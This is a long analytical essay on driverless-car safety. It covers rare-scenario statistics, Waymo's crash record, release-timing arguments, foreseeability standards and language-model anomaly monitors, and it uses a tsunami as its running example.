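To illustrate with invented figures, if a camera is 1.4 metres above the ground and a kangaroo is 0.7 metres off the ground in mid-hop, a kangaroo 30 metres away seems to be 60 metres away. The designers had not accounted for the hop. An entry on a list can therefore look complete while missing an important detail.

The BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* identifies the system as Large Animal Detection, which Volvo fitted to its 2017 S90 and XC90 models. Volvo said the problem with kangaroos would not delay driverless cars. The company found the fault by testing in Australia, as people who favour longer lists of scenarios would recommend, but it tested there because it already knew that kangaroos were a danger.

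### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

A distribution has a heavy tail when very many kinds of rare events together make up a large share of what happens. Koopman thinks dangerous surprises on the road are distributed this way. If so, developers could spend years fixing each problem they encounter and hardly reduce the total risk.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary worlds. In each, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, so a developer who tests it for a billion miles sees about 1,000 surprises.

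In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs about once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the other world there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs about once every 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only about 1 per cent of these kinds. Even if the developer fixes every one it finds, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

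A developer who looked only at how often surprises happened would think the two worlds were identical. This is a serious objection to what Koopman calls a "drive/fail/fix" process in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his paper on the subject. But the numbers are invented, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the slides. Roads might be much more like the world with 100 kinds.

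There are probably very many kinds of unforeseen scenario, partly because ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then continue. If the person is a road worker holding up the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car trained on many examples of people, poles and stop signs could still get this wrong.

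The failures that reach the news are weaker evidence for a heavy tail. Tech Brew (2026) notes that many robotaxi mishaps happen in relatively common situations, such as driving near a school bus. Koopman would still call them edge cases, because he applies the term to anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He adds that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. Under this rule, which may be useful for engineers, a count of edge cases cannot show whether rare events cause most of the harm.

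### Estimating how many surprises will be new

A developer can use the Good-Turing estimate to work out roughly how much of the tail of rare scenarios is still unseen, without knowing what those scenarios are. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they have not yet recorded.

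Suppose that a fraction *pₖ* of all surprises are of kind *k*, and that the surprises are independent. The chance that kind *k* has not appeared after *N* surprises is (1 − *pₖ*)ᴺ. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is therefore

*U* = Σ *pₖ*(1 − *pₖ*)ᴺ.

The developer cannot work this out directly, because the fractions are unknown. But let *N₁* be the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Its expected value is Σ *Npₖ*(1 − *pₖ*)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by *N* gives the same sum as *U*, apart from an exponent of *N* − 1 in place of *N*, which makes almost no difference when *N* is large. So

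*U* ≈ *N₁*/*N*,

and the developer can find both numbers in a log of past surprises.

The estimate would quickly distinguish Koopman's two worlds. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises in the log would be the only one of their kind, so about 99 per cent of further surprises would be of a new kind. With only 100 kinds, the log would probably contain no kind that appeared just once.

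Koopman's second world is an extreme case, because all its kinds are equally rare. In a more realistic world, a few kinds would be common and the rest increasingly rare. The table compares a world of 1,000 equally likely kinds with one where the probability of the *k*th most common kind is proportional to 1/*k*². Both worlds are invented, and the figures are averages.

| | 1,000 equally likely kinds | Probabilities falling as 1/*k*² |
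|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen after 10,000 surprises | Almost all 1,000 | About 138 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | About 0.5 | About 69 |
| Share of further surprises that are new | About 0.005% | About 0.7% |
| The same share after 1,000,000 surprises | Practically zero | About 0.07% |

The developer in the heavy-tailed world has a much shorter list and much more left to discover. The length of a list is therefore a poor measure of how complete it is. A better guide is the number of kinds of scenario that have turned up only once, which make up half of this developer's list.

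In the heavy-tailed world, the share of new surprises is roughly 0.69/√*N*, so a hundred times as much data cuts it only tenfold. The developer would need roughly 200 million surprises to reduce it to 0.005 per cent, the share in the other world. At Koopman's rate of one surprise per million miles, even the first 10,000 would take 10 billion miles of driving.

Templeton expected the events still missing from the list to become negligible, and he is right that the unknown part shrinks. If all kinds of events are equally likely, it shrinks fast enough to justify his confidence. But it shrinks so slowly under a heavy-tailed distribution that developers could not rely on driving alone.

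The estimate is also a little unfair to Templeton, because developers can imagine an event or find it on film before their own cars encounter it. Neither is harder just because the event is rare on the road. A car may also respond correctly to a kind of event it has never encountered. For example, it may avoid its first armadillo as it would any other small obstacle.

If a fleet is growing fast, strange new incidents may appear in the news more and more often even while the risk per mile is falling. In the heavy-tailed world, a fleet meets 138 kinds of surprise in its first 10,000 surprises and about 1,240 more by the time it reaches 1,000,000. Koopman rightly says that more cars in more cities will encounter more edge cases, but that alone would not show that the cars are getting worse.

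A developer could help settle the dispute by publishing how many new kinds of unforeseen situation its fleet encounters per million miles, and how that number has changed over time. No developer appears to have done so for 2025 or 2026. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from a company that makes driving systems, says that recent weeks had brought several new examples of driverless cars struggling in unusual situations. This confirms that new situations are still arising, but does not show how quickly they are becoming rarer. Koopman forecasts that catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all. He offers this as a judgement and gives no calculation.

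### Where the estimate can mislead

The calculation assumes that the kinds of surprise and their probabilities stay the same. Before electric scooters reached the streets, no log could have contained one, and a low *N₁*/*N* would have given no warning of them. If new kinds of event keep arriving, the share of new surprises will level off above zero.

The calculation also assumes that surprises are independent. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) discuss a developer who claims they can fix each unusual case before a similar one causes harm. They object that edge cases may be correlated, so that several occur together. A tsunami would hit every car on a stretch of coast within minutes, leaving no time to learn from the first. If 100 cars reported the same wave, the log would make it look like a familiar kind of event with 100 examples,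 so the developer should count those reports as one event.

The estimate also depends on what the developer counts as a kind. A developer who puts all animals in one category, "animal on road", will have few singletons and a reassuring estimate. If the developer separates kangaroos from moose, and hopping kangaroos from standing ones, the number of singletons rises even though the roads are the same. Two companies with similar experience could therefore publish very different figures, and a regulator would have to make them use the same categories before comparing them. The best categories would group events that need the same response from the car.

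The estimate also ignores harm. Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare events with severe consequences can matter as much as frequent ones with milder consequences. Suppose 0.7 per cent of surprises are of a new kind, and these are 100 times as likely as familiar ones to injure somebody. They would then cause about 41 per cent of the injuries. Developers should therefore record how serious each surprise was as well as how often each kind occurred.

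### The curse of rarity

Even when a rare event is in the data, a car may learn little from it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity. They distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows very quickly as conditions are added, as in the example with ten conditions.

Developers train a neural network by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers. For each adjustment, they calculate which change would improve the network's performance on each example in a batch, then average the results. Most driving examples involve no danger. In Liu and Feng's model, these ordinary examples add random noise and, on average, nothing useful for safety, so the useful information comes from the few dangerous examples.

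Let *ρ* be the proportion of examples that are dangerous. Liu and Feng compare an average that includes everything with one that sets the ordinary examples' contributions to zero. Both averages have the same expected value. If *σ*²(all) is the variance per example when everything counts, and *σ*²(dangerous) is the variance when only the dangerous examples count, then

*σ*²(all) ≥ *σ*²(dangerous)/*ρ*.

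If one example in a million is dangerous, including the ordinary driving makes the variance of the estimated adjustment to the network at least a million times as large. The developer would then need at least a million times as many examples to estimate the adjustment with the same precision. A fleet could record a rare event and still not give the network a clear enough signal to learn from it.

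The inequality depends on the assumption that the typical size of an example's contribution is unrelated to whether the example is dangerous. Liu and Feng argue that this is plausible early in training, when the network's numbers are still largely random. It becomes less plausible once the network handles ordinary driving well, since examples of ordinary driving should then call for only small adjustments. The factor of a million therefore describes the start of training more convincingly than the whole process.

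Their most direct remedy is to train only on dangerous events. Developers would have to include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network is also trained on examples of successful avoidance, and cut out the part of each recording before the danger began. This could make much better use of rare events that somebody has already identified. The selection would not include events that nobody has recorded or imagined, so the remedy helps more with untested and mishandled scenarios than with unlisted ones.

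Mobileye has published a mathematical argument that supports a similar view. It used a simplified model in which most situations are familiar, there is a long tail of rare ones, and several responses to the same situation may be correct. The company concluded that these features make learning from additional data less efficient, and it conjectures that large networks would do worse than the model suggests. Mobileye sells an alternative to collecting more data, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

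### Downer's argument about unavoidable errors

In his 2011 article "737-Cabriolet", the sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents reveal errors that no reasonable testing programme would have exposed. His example is a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight, in which a Boeing 737 lost a large section of its cabin roof over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Engineers had expected any crack in the metal skin to open a small flap that would let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up and the roof tore away.

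Downer argues that engineers cannot test a machine in every condition it will encounter, so they have to judge which conditions matter, and those judgements rest on theories that may be wrong. Engineers can test some of their assumptions, but each further test relies on more assumptions. Sooner or later, an assumption that experts had good reason to believe will turn out to be false. Downer calls an accident caused in this way an epistemic accident. He expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative technology, where engineers have less experience with which to correct their theories.

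Downer's argument goes further than Koopman's heavy-tail argument, which allows that a developer could in principle find every kind of surprise by driving far enough before release. In Downer's argument, engineers might test the right scenario and still get a false pass, because the test left out a condition that nobody had reason to think important.

Neither the Tempe crash nor the kangaroo problem fits his description, because Uber could have exposed its error by having someone push a bicycle across a test track, and Volvo did expose its own by going to Australia. A better example comes from Li and colleagues, who found that most of the autopilots they tested could handle the hardest version of a scenario but fail easier ones. This contradicts a reasonable assumption, though they discovered it in a simulator, before anybody was hurt.

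Some people would dispute even the Aloha case. Official investigators concluded that the airline's maintenance programme had failed to detect serious damage to the plane, which suggests that better inspection could have prevented the accident. Downer could answer that the damage seems obviously important only because people now know what it led to.

The best reply to Downer is that his argument shows that some accidents are unavoidable, but not that there will be many. Developers can also measure the effects of a mistaken assumption without knowing what it is, because any crashes it causes will appear in the fleet's record. Investigators can then look for the cause and correct it. Downer himself says that epistemic accidents teach engineers something new.

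This reply works well for errors that cause harm fairly often, since a large fleet will soon have enough crashes to reveal the pattern. It works badly for an error that matters only in a tsunami, because a fleet could drive for decades with an excellent record and then lose many cars in one afternoon.

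## The case for releasing cars that are safer on average

Hollander did not expect his catalogue to catch everything. In his Foretellix post, he argued that driverless cars would have far fewer accidents than people do, but would have some that a human driver never would. He thought society had to accept this tradeoff. He expected some of the faults behind those accidents to remain even when the cars were 100 times safer than people, and wrote that it "would be immoral to wait until then".

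### Hollander's arithmetic and the cost of waiting

Hollander put US road deaths at about 30,000 a year and imagined driverless cars replacing 5 per cent of all cars. The replaced cars would have accounted for 1,500 deaths a year, while driverless cars would account for 300 if they were five times safer. Hollander expected those 300 deaths to be front-page news and to lead to stricter verification, but not to a ban, because the cars would save 1,200 lives a year.

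On this reasoning, only the total number of deaths matters, not how the 300 people die. The cars might prevent 90 per cent of the 1,500 ordinary deaths a year, leaving 150, and cause another 150 through mistakes that no person would make, such as stopping in front of a tsunami, for the same total of 300. Strange deaths would count against release only if they outnumbered the 1,350 ordinary deaths that the cars prevent each year.

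The sum also leaves out who bears the risk. A sober, experienced driver whose own risk is a tenth of the average would double it by switching to a car five times safer than average. That driver would still benefit when drunk or reckless drivers switched, but a person who dies in a driverless car might have driven home safely.

The best-known support for the claim that delay leads to more deaths comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, an American research organisation. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they modelled. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and do 80 per cent of US driving after 40 years. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and buyers adopt them faster. Early release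 saves 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 for late release.

Releasing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long term in every modelled future. It also saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of them, according to a passage from the full report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

Most of the benefit depends on the assumption that cars improve quickly once they are on sale. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. At that level, cars that did 80 per cent of the driving would save about 3,000 lives a year if they were 10 per cent safer than people, and nearly 27,000 if they were 90 per cent safer. Kalra and Groves expected wide use to speed up the improvement, because the software learns from the miles it drives. Alain Kornhauser, a transportation engineer who advises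 a Princeton University team on autonomous vehicles, similarly said in Scientific American that letting the cars roam more freely and learn faster would be worth the risk. If developers can make most of the same progress in simulators or with small fleets, early release gains less, although each year without a much safer car still brings deaths that such a car would have prevented.

Kalra thought the right threshold for releasing cars lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She did not recommend releasing them as soon as they beat the average driver, and warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. Her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

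### What miles without an accident can show

The argument needs evidence that the cars really are safer. The reasoning behind the 3*B* test distance for needless braking applies to any accidents that happen independently at a constant rate. After *n* miles without one, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate per mile, *λ*, comes from the equation below, where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*:

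exp(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a fleet has driven 3 million miles without an injury, we can be 95 per cent confident that its injury rate is no more than one per million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans died on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 578 million.

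Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it lies below a limit. To estimate it to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, researchers need about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because they would have fewer deaths per mile. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release.

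These distances depend on the statistical method. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. Injuries are also far easier to study than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse.

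### Waymo's record and its critics

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it did not meet their condition of having no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and a man died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the crash still counts if fatal crashes are counted regardless of blame. At the national rate, human driving over the same distance would lead to about three deaths, so a difference of one or two either way would prove little. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

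The evidence is much better for less severe outcomes. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 or so that the human benchmark predicts over the same distance. The studies behind the method come largely from Waymo's staff. Kusano, Scanlon and their five co-authors, who published the first big comparison in 2023, all gave Waymo addresses. But journals have since published this work after peer review, and Waymo releases the data.

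The main independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The institute's researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from the federal crash reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| | Waymo's own figures | IIHS study |
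|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human benchmark | Crashes on similar roads in the same areas, without freeways | About 222 billion miles in the same places and years |
| Main result | 82% fewer crashes with any injury | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police |
| Injury crashes | As above | 81% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer crashes with any injury | 35% fewer crashes worth reporting |
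| Austin | 84% fewer crashes with any injury | 4% more crashes worth reporting, from a small sample |

The two studies agree closely on injuries. Their San Francisco results differ partly because they count different crashes over different years, so the gap does not show that either study is wrong. The choice of outcome and period can change a headline percentage considerably.

Empty cars complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes in the federal files involved an empty automated car. Among more serious crashes, 28 per cent of driverless ones injured someone, against 66 per cent of comparable human ones. The driverless share rose to 44 per cent when Jang counted only automated cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of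 the apparent gap. Because this finding concerns the severity of crashes that happen, it does not mean that Waymo's reduction in injuries per mile shrinks by 42 per cent. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82 per cent.

Others object to using the average human driver as the benchmark, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than humans "better than nothing" but still an unlivable standard. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulation, but it says it cannot do so on the road because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

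The figures also apply only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. Quartz (2026), summarising a Los Angeles Times report, notes that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo can cite Atlanta as evidence that its results carry over to new places. The city has a different road layout, and Waymo (2026) reports 86 per cent fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. The published comparison excludes freeways, however. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" after cars drove into a closed construction zone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. There were no injuries or collisions, so the incident would not have appeared in the crash statistics even if they had covered freeways.

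A defender of Waymo's record conceded in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that analysis of that record would be more credible from outsiders, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton". IIHS has since done its own analysis, but it relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. It could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. Favourable statistics about Waymo are therefore not evidence that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers.

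### Why a good average says little about disasters

Waymo argues that its crash rate would be higher if its cars could not handle many of the challenges that people face in a lifetime of driving. This is persuasive for situations that its fleet encounters regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much less so for a disaster that the fleet has never encountered.

A hazard that strikes once in 50 years on average and traps 500 driverless cars each time would trap an average of 10 cars a year. For a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, that is 5 trapped cars per 100 million miles. If one person died in each car, this hazard alone would kill people at more than four times the overall US rate of road deaths per mile. Waymo's fleet already drives about 200 million miles a year. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational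 Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, and the company added about 100 million in the next six months.

The chance that ten years pass without the event is

exp(−10/50) ≈ 0.82.

The company would then have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no trapped cars in 2 billion miles. If it saw none, an analyst using the 3/*n* formula would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.15 trapped cars per 100 million miles, although the true rate is 33 times that limit.

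The formula fails because it assumes that cars become trapped independently of one another. If they became trapped one by one at the same average rate, the expected number of cases in ten years would be 100, and the chance of seeing none would be exp(−100), or practically zero. But a tsunami traps all 500 cars at once, so the analyst should count years instead of miles. Ten years without such a tsunami show only that it happens no more than 3/10 times a year, which allows up to 150 trapped cars a year, or 75 per 100 million miles. That bound is 500 times looser than the first because each tsunami traps 500 cars.

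Showing that a disaster such as a tsunami strikes a coast no more than once in 50 years would take 150 years without one. A fleet ten times the size would collect miles ten times as fast but would still need 150 years. Operating on several distant coasts would shorten the wait a little, since each coast has its own chance of a disaster.

Cars need not fail in perfect unison for this to matter. If the outcomes of any two cars in a group of 500 have a correlation of *ρ*, the group gives as much information about the average failure rate as

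500/(1 + 499*ρ*)

independent cars. With a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about 10.

Human drivers facing the same hazard do not all respond alike. In the Yamada film, several drivers turned round early and one almost turned too late. Cars running the same software on the same road are likely to make the same choice, so nearly all may escape or nearly all may be caught. Three Waymos entered the closed construction zone on Route 101 in California. This may well have been a single mistake, though a crash log would count three. In a larger example, the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 left many Waymos stalled at the same time. Shared software also has an advantage, because one good repair can fix every car.

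None of this refutes Hollander's principle, but the average used to decide on release has to include disasters. At the US death rate, people driving 200 million miles a year would have about 2.2 deaths, and cars five times safer would prevent about 1.7 of them. The imagined disaster traps an average of 10 cars a year. Release still saves lives overall if fewer than about 17 per cent of those cars have a death that human drivers would have avoided. Above that, it causes more deaths than it prevents, even though the company's published record would probably look excellent for decades. The company cannot learn this percentage from ordinary driving, and would have to estimate it from simulated floods, the history of the coast and tests of how its cars respond.

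In eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, Dr Slotkin compares Waymo's results to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the benefit is overwhelming. The comparison supports wider use of the cars, but a trial that ends early is also a poor way to discover a rare side effect. Slotkin wants independent checks of the data and fuller reporting of crashes and miles, which would at least allow researchers to look for rare problems with the cars.

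### Reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents

Regulators and standards bodies also ask which accidents a maker should have prevented. In 2019 the United Nations forum on vehicle rules set out the principle that an automated vehicle must not cause deaths or injuries that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association built its safety guidance around this principle, and ISO 34502, a 2022 standard on evaluating automated cars with scenarios, also uses it. Under this principle, a maker must prevent accidents that a sensible engineer would have anticipated and a competent and careful driver would have avoided, but it need not prevent every accident, however strange.

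United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, gives figures for that driver's reactions. In its model for a car cutting in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, then 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 *g*, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. In the earlier case of a car cutting in at 80 km/h ahead of one travelling at 100, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres before the model driver matches the other car's speed. A collision is therefore preventable if the car cuts in 20 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 6 metres ahead, in which case the maker would not have to answer for it.

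The standard of a competent and careful driver is stricter than the average in one respect, because the average includes drivers who are drunk or asleep. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both ideas, calling for principles under which driverless cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall.

Tsunamis are foreseeable in coastal Japan, where prefectures publish maps of the land they could flood. Even a map that shows a place as safe may not excuse a failure to prepare. At Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, which the official map placed outside the expected flood zone, 74 pupils died in the 2011 tsunami. The Sendai High Court ruled in 2018 that the school and local authorities should have prepared for a tsunami anyway, and Japan's Supreme Court let the decision stand. A school owes its pupils more than a car maker owes the public,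 so the ruling does not settle what a court would expect of a robotaxi company, but it suggests that not having been told a road could flood would be a weak defence.

Whether the accident is preventable depends on the traffic and how close the water is. The driver in Yamada escaped, so a maker could hardly call his situation hopeless, but even the most careful driver might die if the water were closer or the road were blocked. The answer also changes if the assessment begins at the first warning, when a careful driver might have left the coast or never set out.

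Phoenix is in a desert more than 300 metres above sea level, so a maker that operated only there could reasonably leave tsunamis off its list of hazards. But Arizona has flash floods, which can send fast water full of debris across a road. Engineers could therefore foresee the hazard in Phoenix, as they could on a coast, if they defined it as "moving water ahead" rather than "tsunami". Waymo has already recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software led some of them into standing water. A company that took its Phoenix software to the Japanese coast would also have to reconsider every hazard it had reasonably ignored in the desert.

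The test is hard to reconcile with Hollander's proposal that society tolerate some accidents that no human driver would have had, because a competent and careful driver would have prevented those accidents. After such an accident, the maker can escape responsibility only by showing that the situation was not reasonably foreseeable. Hollander's failure to think of tsunamis would not prove this, because one engineer can overlook something that was reasonably foreseeable. A maker whose cars save 1,200 lives a year could therefore still be held responsible for one that stopped in front of a tsunami.

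## The case for cars that can reason about situations never tested

The drivers in Yamada had probably never encountered a tsunami on the road, yet several turned round in time because they knew roughly what a mass of moving water does to a car. Some engineers want to give driverless cars similar general knowledge, so that a car can respond sensibly to an event its makers never listed.

In 2016, a reader of *How would a robocar handle an oncoming tsunami?* asked Templeton how a car would tell the smoke of a garden bonfire from that of a forest fire. He replied that neural networks would be good at such judgements, perhaps soon better than people.

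Large language models have since made the idea more plausible. They learn from huge amounts of internet text, and vision-language models learn from images as well. That material includes accounts of tsunamis, so a model may have learned useful facts about them even if nobody at the car company ever considered one.

### A language model that monitors the car

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which ordinary software drives the car while a language model monitors for trouble. The paper starts from cases in which some Tesla cars reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a lorry and others braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The software recognised the objects but did not account for their context.

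Their monitor checked the camera image twice a second. An object detector turned each image into a short written description, and a language model then judged whether anything in the description might confuse the car. In a driving simulator, the monitor flagged 92 per cent of 50 unusual sights, including elephants and boats as well as the lorries and billboards. It also raised false alarms in 46 per cent of its checks on drives past ordinary traffic lights. The object detector caused most of the errors, sometimes by reporting a billboard that did not exist. With correct descriptions, the language model flagged every unusual sight, and false alarms at ordinary lights fell to 15 per cent.

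The scoring was generous because a single alarm at any time while the odd sight was in view counted as a success, whereas false alarms were counted check by check. The monitor's overall false-alarm rate was 22 per cent. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would flag 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92 per cent, of the sights that stayed in view for five seconds, which is ten checks.

Better evidence comes from a comparison with an older method, which measures how far an image differs from images of ordinary driving. On the drives that contained odd sights, the older method caught 48 per cent of them and raised false alarms in 37 per cent of the other checks. The language model's false-alarm rate on those drives was 12 per cent.

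The monitor was also slow. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore put a fast check in front of the slow one. A small model converts each scene into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar scenes have similar vectors. The system stores the vectors **e**₁, **e**₂ and so on from ordinary trips. In the simplest version, a new scene with vector **e** gets the anomaly score

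*s* = −max (**e** · **e**ᵢ)/(|**e**| |**e**ᵢ|),

where the maximum is over all the stored scenes. The score is −1 if the new scene's vector points in exactly the same direction as a stored one, and rises as the scene becomes less familiar. An alarm goes off when the score is higher than 95 per cent of the scores for ordinary scenes.

The alarm starts a large language model, which assesses whether the oddity is dangerous and, if so, selects one of several prepared fallbacks. While the model runs, the planning software allows only movements that keep those fallbacks possible, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone always reached the fallback the model selected. When the planner did not account for the model's delay, the drone reached it in only 23 per cent of flights. Sinha and colleagues also flew the full system on a real drone, but their driving tests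 were simulated and covered only the detection of odd scenes.

The best version of the fast check caught 95 per cent of odd driving scenes with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate when given correct descriptions of the objects. A version that worked directly from images did nearly as well until the researchers removed the test routes from its stored experience. Its false-alarm rate then rose from 5 to 57 per cent because it flagged unfamiliar streets as well as unfamiliar dangers.

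Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is high when danger is rare. If one scene in 100,000 is dangerous, the fast check will raise about 5,000 false alarms for each real danger, which the large model then has to dismiss. In a separate test on written descriptions of odd situations facing an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly intervened in 10 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a car would still make about 500 unnecessary emergency manoeuvres for each real danger.

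### How the monitor might handle a wall of water

Suppose a car with such a monitor is standing 100 metres from a wave moving towards it at 8 metres per second, as in the earlier reversing example. The object detector first has to describe the wave. Elhafsi and colleagues built their detector's vocabulary by listing objects and adding phrases such as "on the bridge". If the vocabulary has no suitable entry, the description might mention a river and some wood, and the language model would have no other information about the scene.

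Given a good description, the language model would probably identify a tsunami. It would also have to predict that the water will reach the car, but a description of a single image doesn't include the water's speed. A wrong label might do no harm if the car still responds correctly. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a new kind of sign for another that also requires it to stop. Similarly, a monitor could mistake the wave for an oncoming lorry and still correctly retreat.

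The model can choose only from the fallbacks that engineers have prepared. Like the simpler safety monitor that Koopman and Wagner suggested, it would be no help against a tsunami if it could only stop the car. Engineers would also have to program the car to retreat quickly.

The wave would reach the standing car in 12.5 seconds. In Sinha and colleagues' timing tests, GPT-4 took about 19 seconds to answer over a network, which would be too late. GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 3 seconds, during which the water would advance 25 metres. A car that then reversed would escape with about 64 metres to spare. The planner's guarantee that fallbacks will stay possible covers only the constraints that engineers have given the planner, so it does not cover a wave that nobody listed.

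### One model that reasons and drives

In the newer design, a single system interprets the scene, writes out its reasoning and plans the car's path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such system from the chip maker NVIDIA. A similar system called Poutine won a 2025 driving challenge run by Waymo.

Alpamayo-R1 first converts camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A vision-language model combines them with the car's recent movements and writes a short reason for the next action, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. Another component, the action expert, then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It starts with a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures, *a*₀, and improves it in small steps:

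*a*ₜ₊δ = *a*ₜ + *δv*(*a*ₜ, *o*, *r*).

Here *o* is what the car has observed, *r* is the written reason, and *v* is the direction of improvement, which the network has learned from human driving. With *δ* = 0.1, ten steps turn the random sequence into a usable plan.

NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries for training and evaluation, and 700,000 video clips with written reasons. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for sound reasons, actions that matched those reasons, and safe, smooth paths.

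This design needs no written vocabulary to detect the wave and no fixed list of fallbacks. In principle, the action expert could produce any path that accelerations and curvatures can describe, including a fast escape in reverse. But the training discourages unusual paths. One part of the reward penalises the model for departing from what the human driver did, and another is zero if the model's stated decision falls outside a closed set.

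The model also has no separate simulator to predict what the water will do next, though NVIDIA lists adding one as future work. In 6.4 seconds the wave would advance 51 metres without reaching the stationary car, so a penalty for collisions within that period would not discourage waiting. The car keeps making new plans, and could still react once the wave was 51 metres away. Reversing then would leave a gap of about 40 metres, but a ten-second turn would take too long. The published experiments used only two forward-facing cameras, so the model could not have seen the road behind it. A 2026 successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, uses up to seven cameras and covers all directions.

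### What the tests on rare scenes held out

*Alpamayo-R1* compares models that NVIDIA trained with and without written reasons.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path in hard recorded scenes, best of six attempts | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
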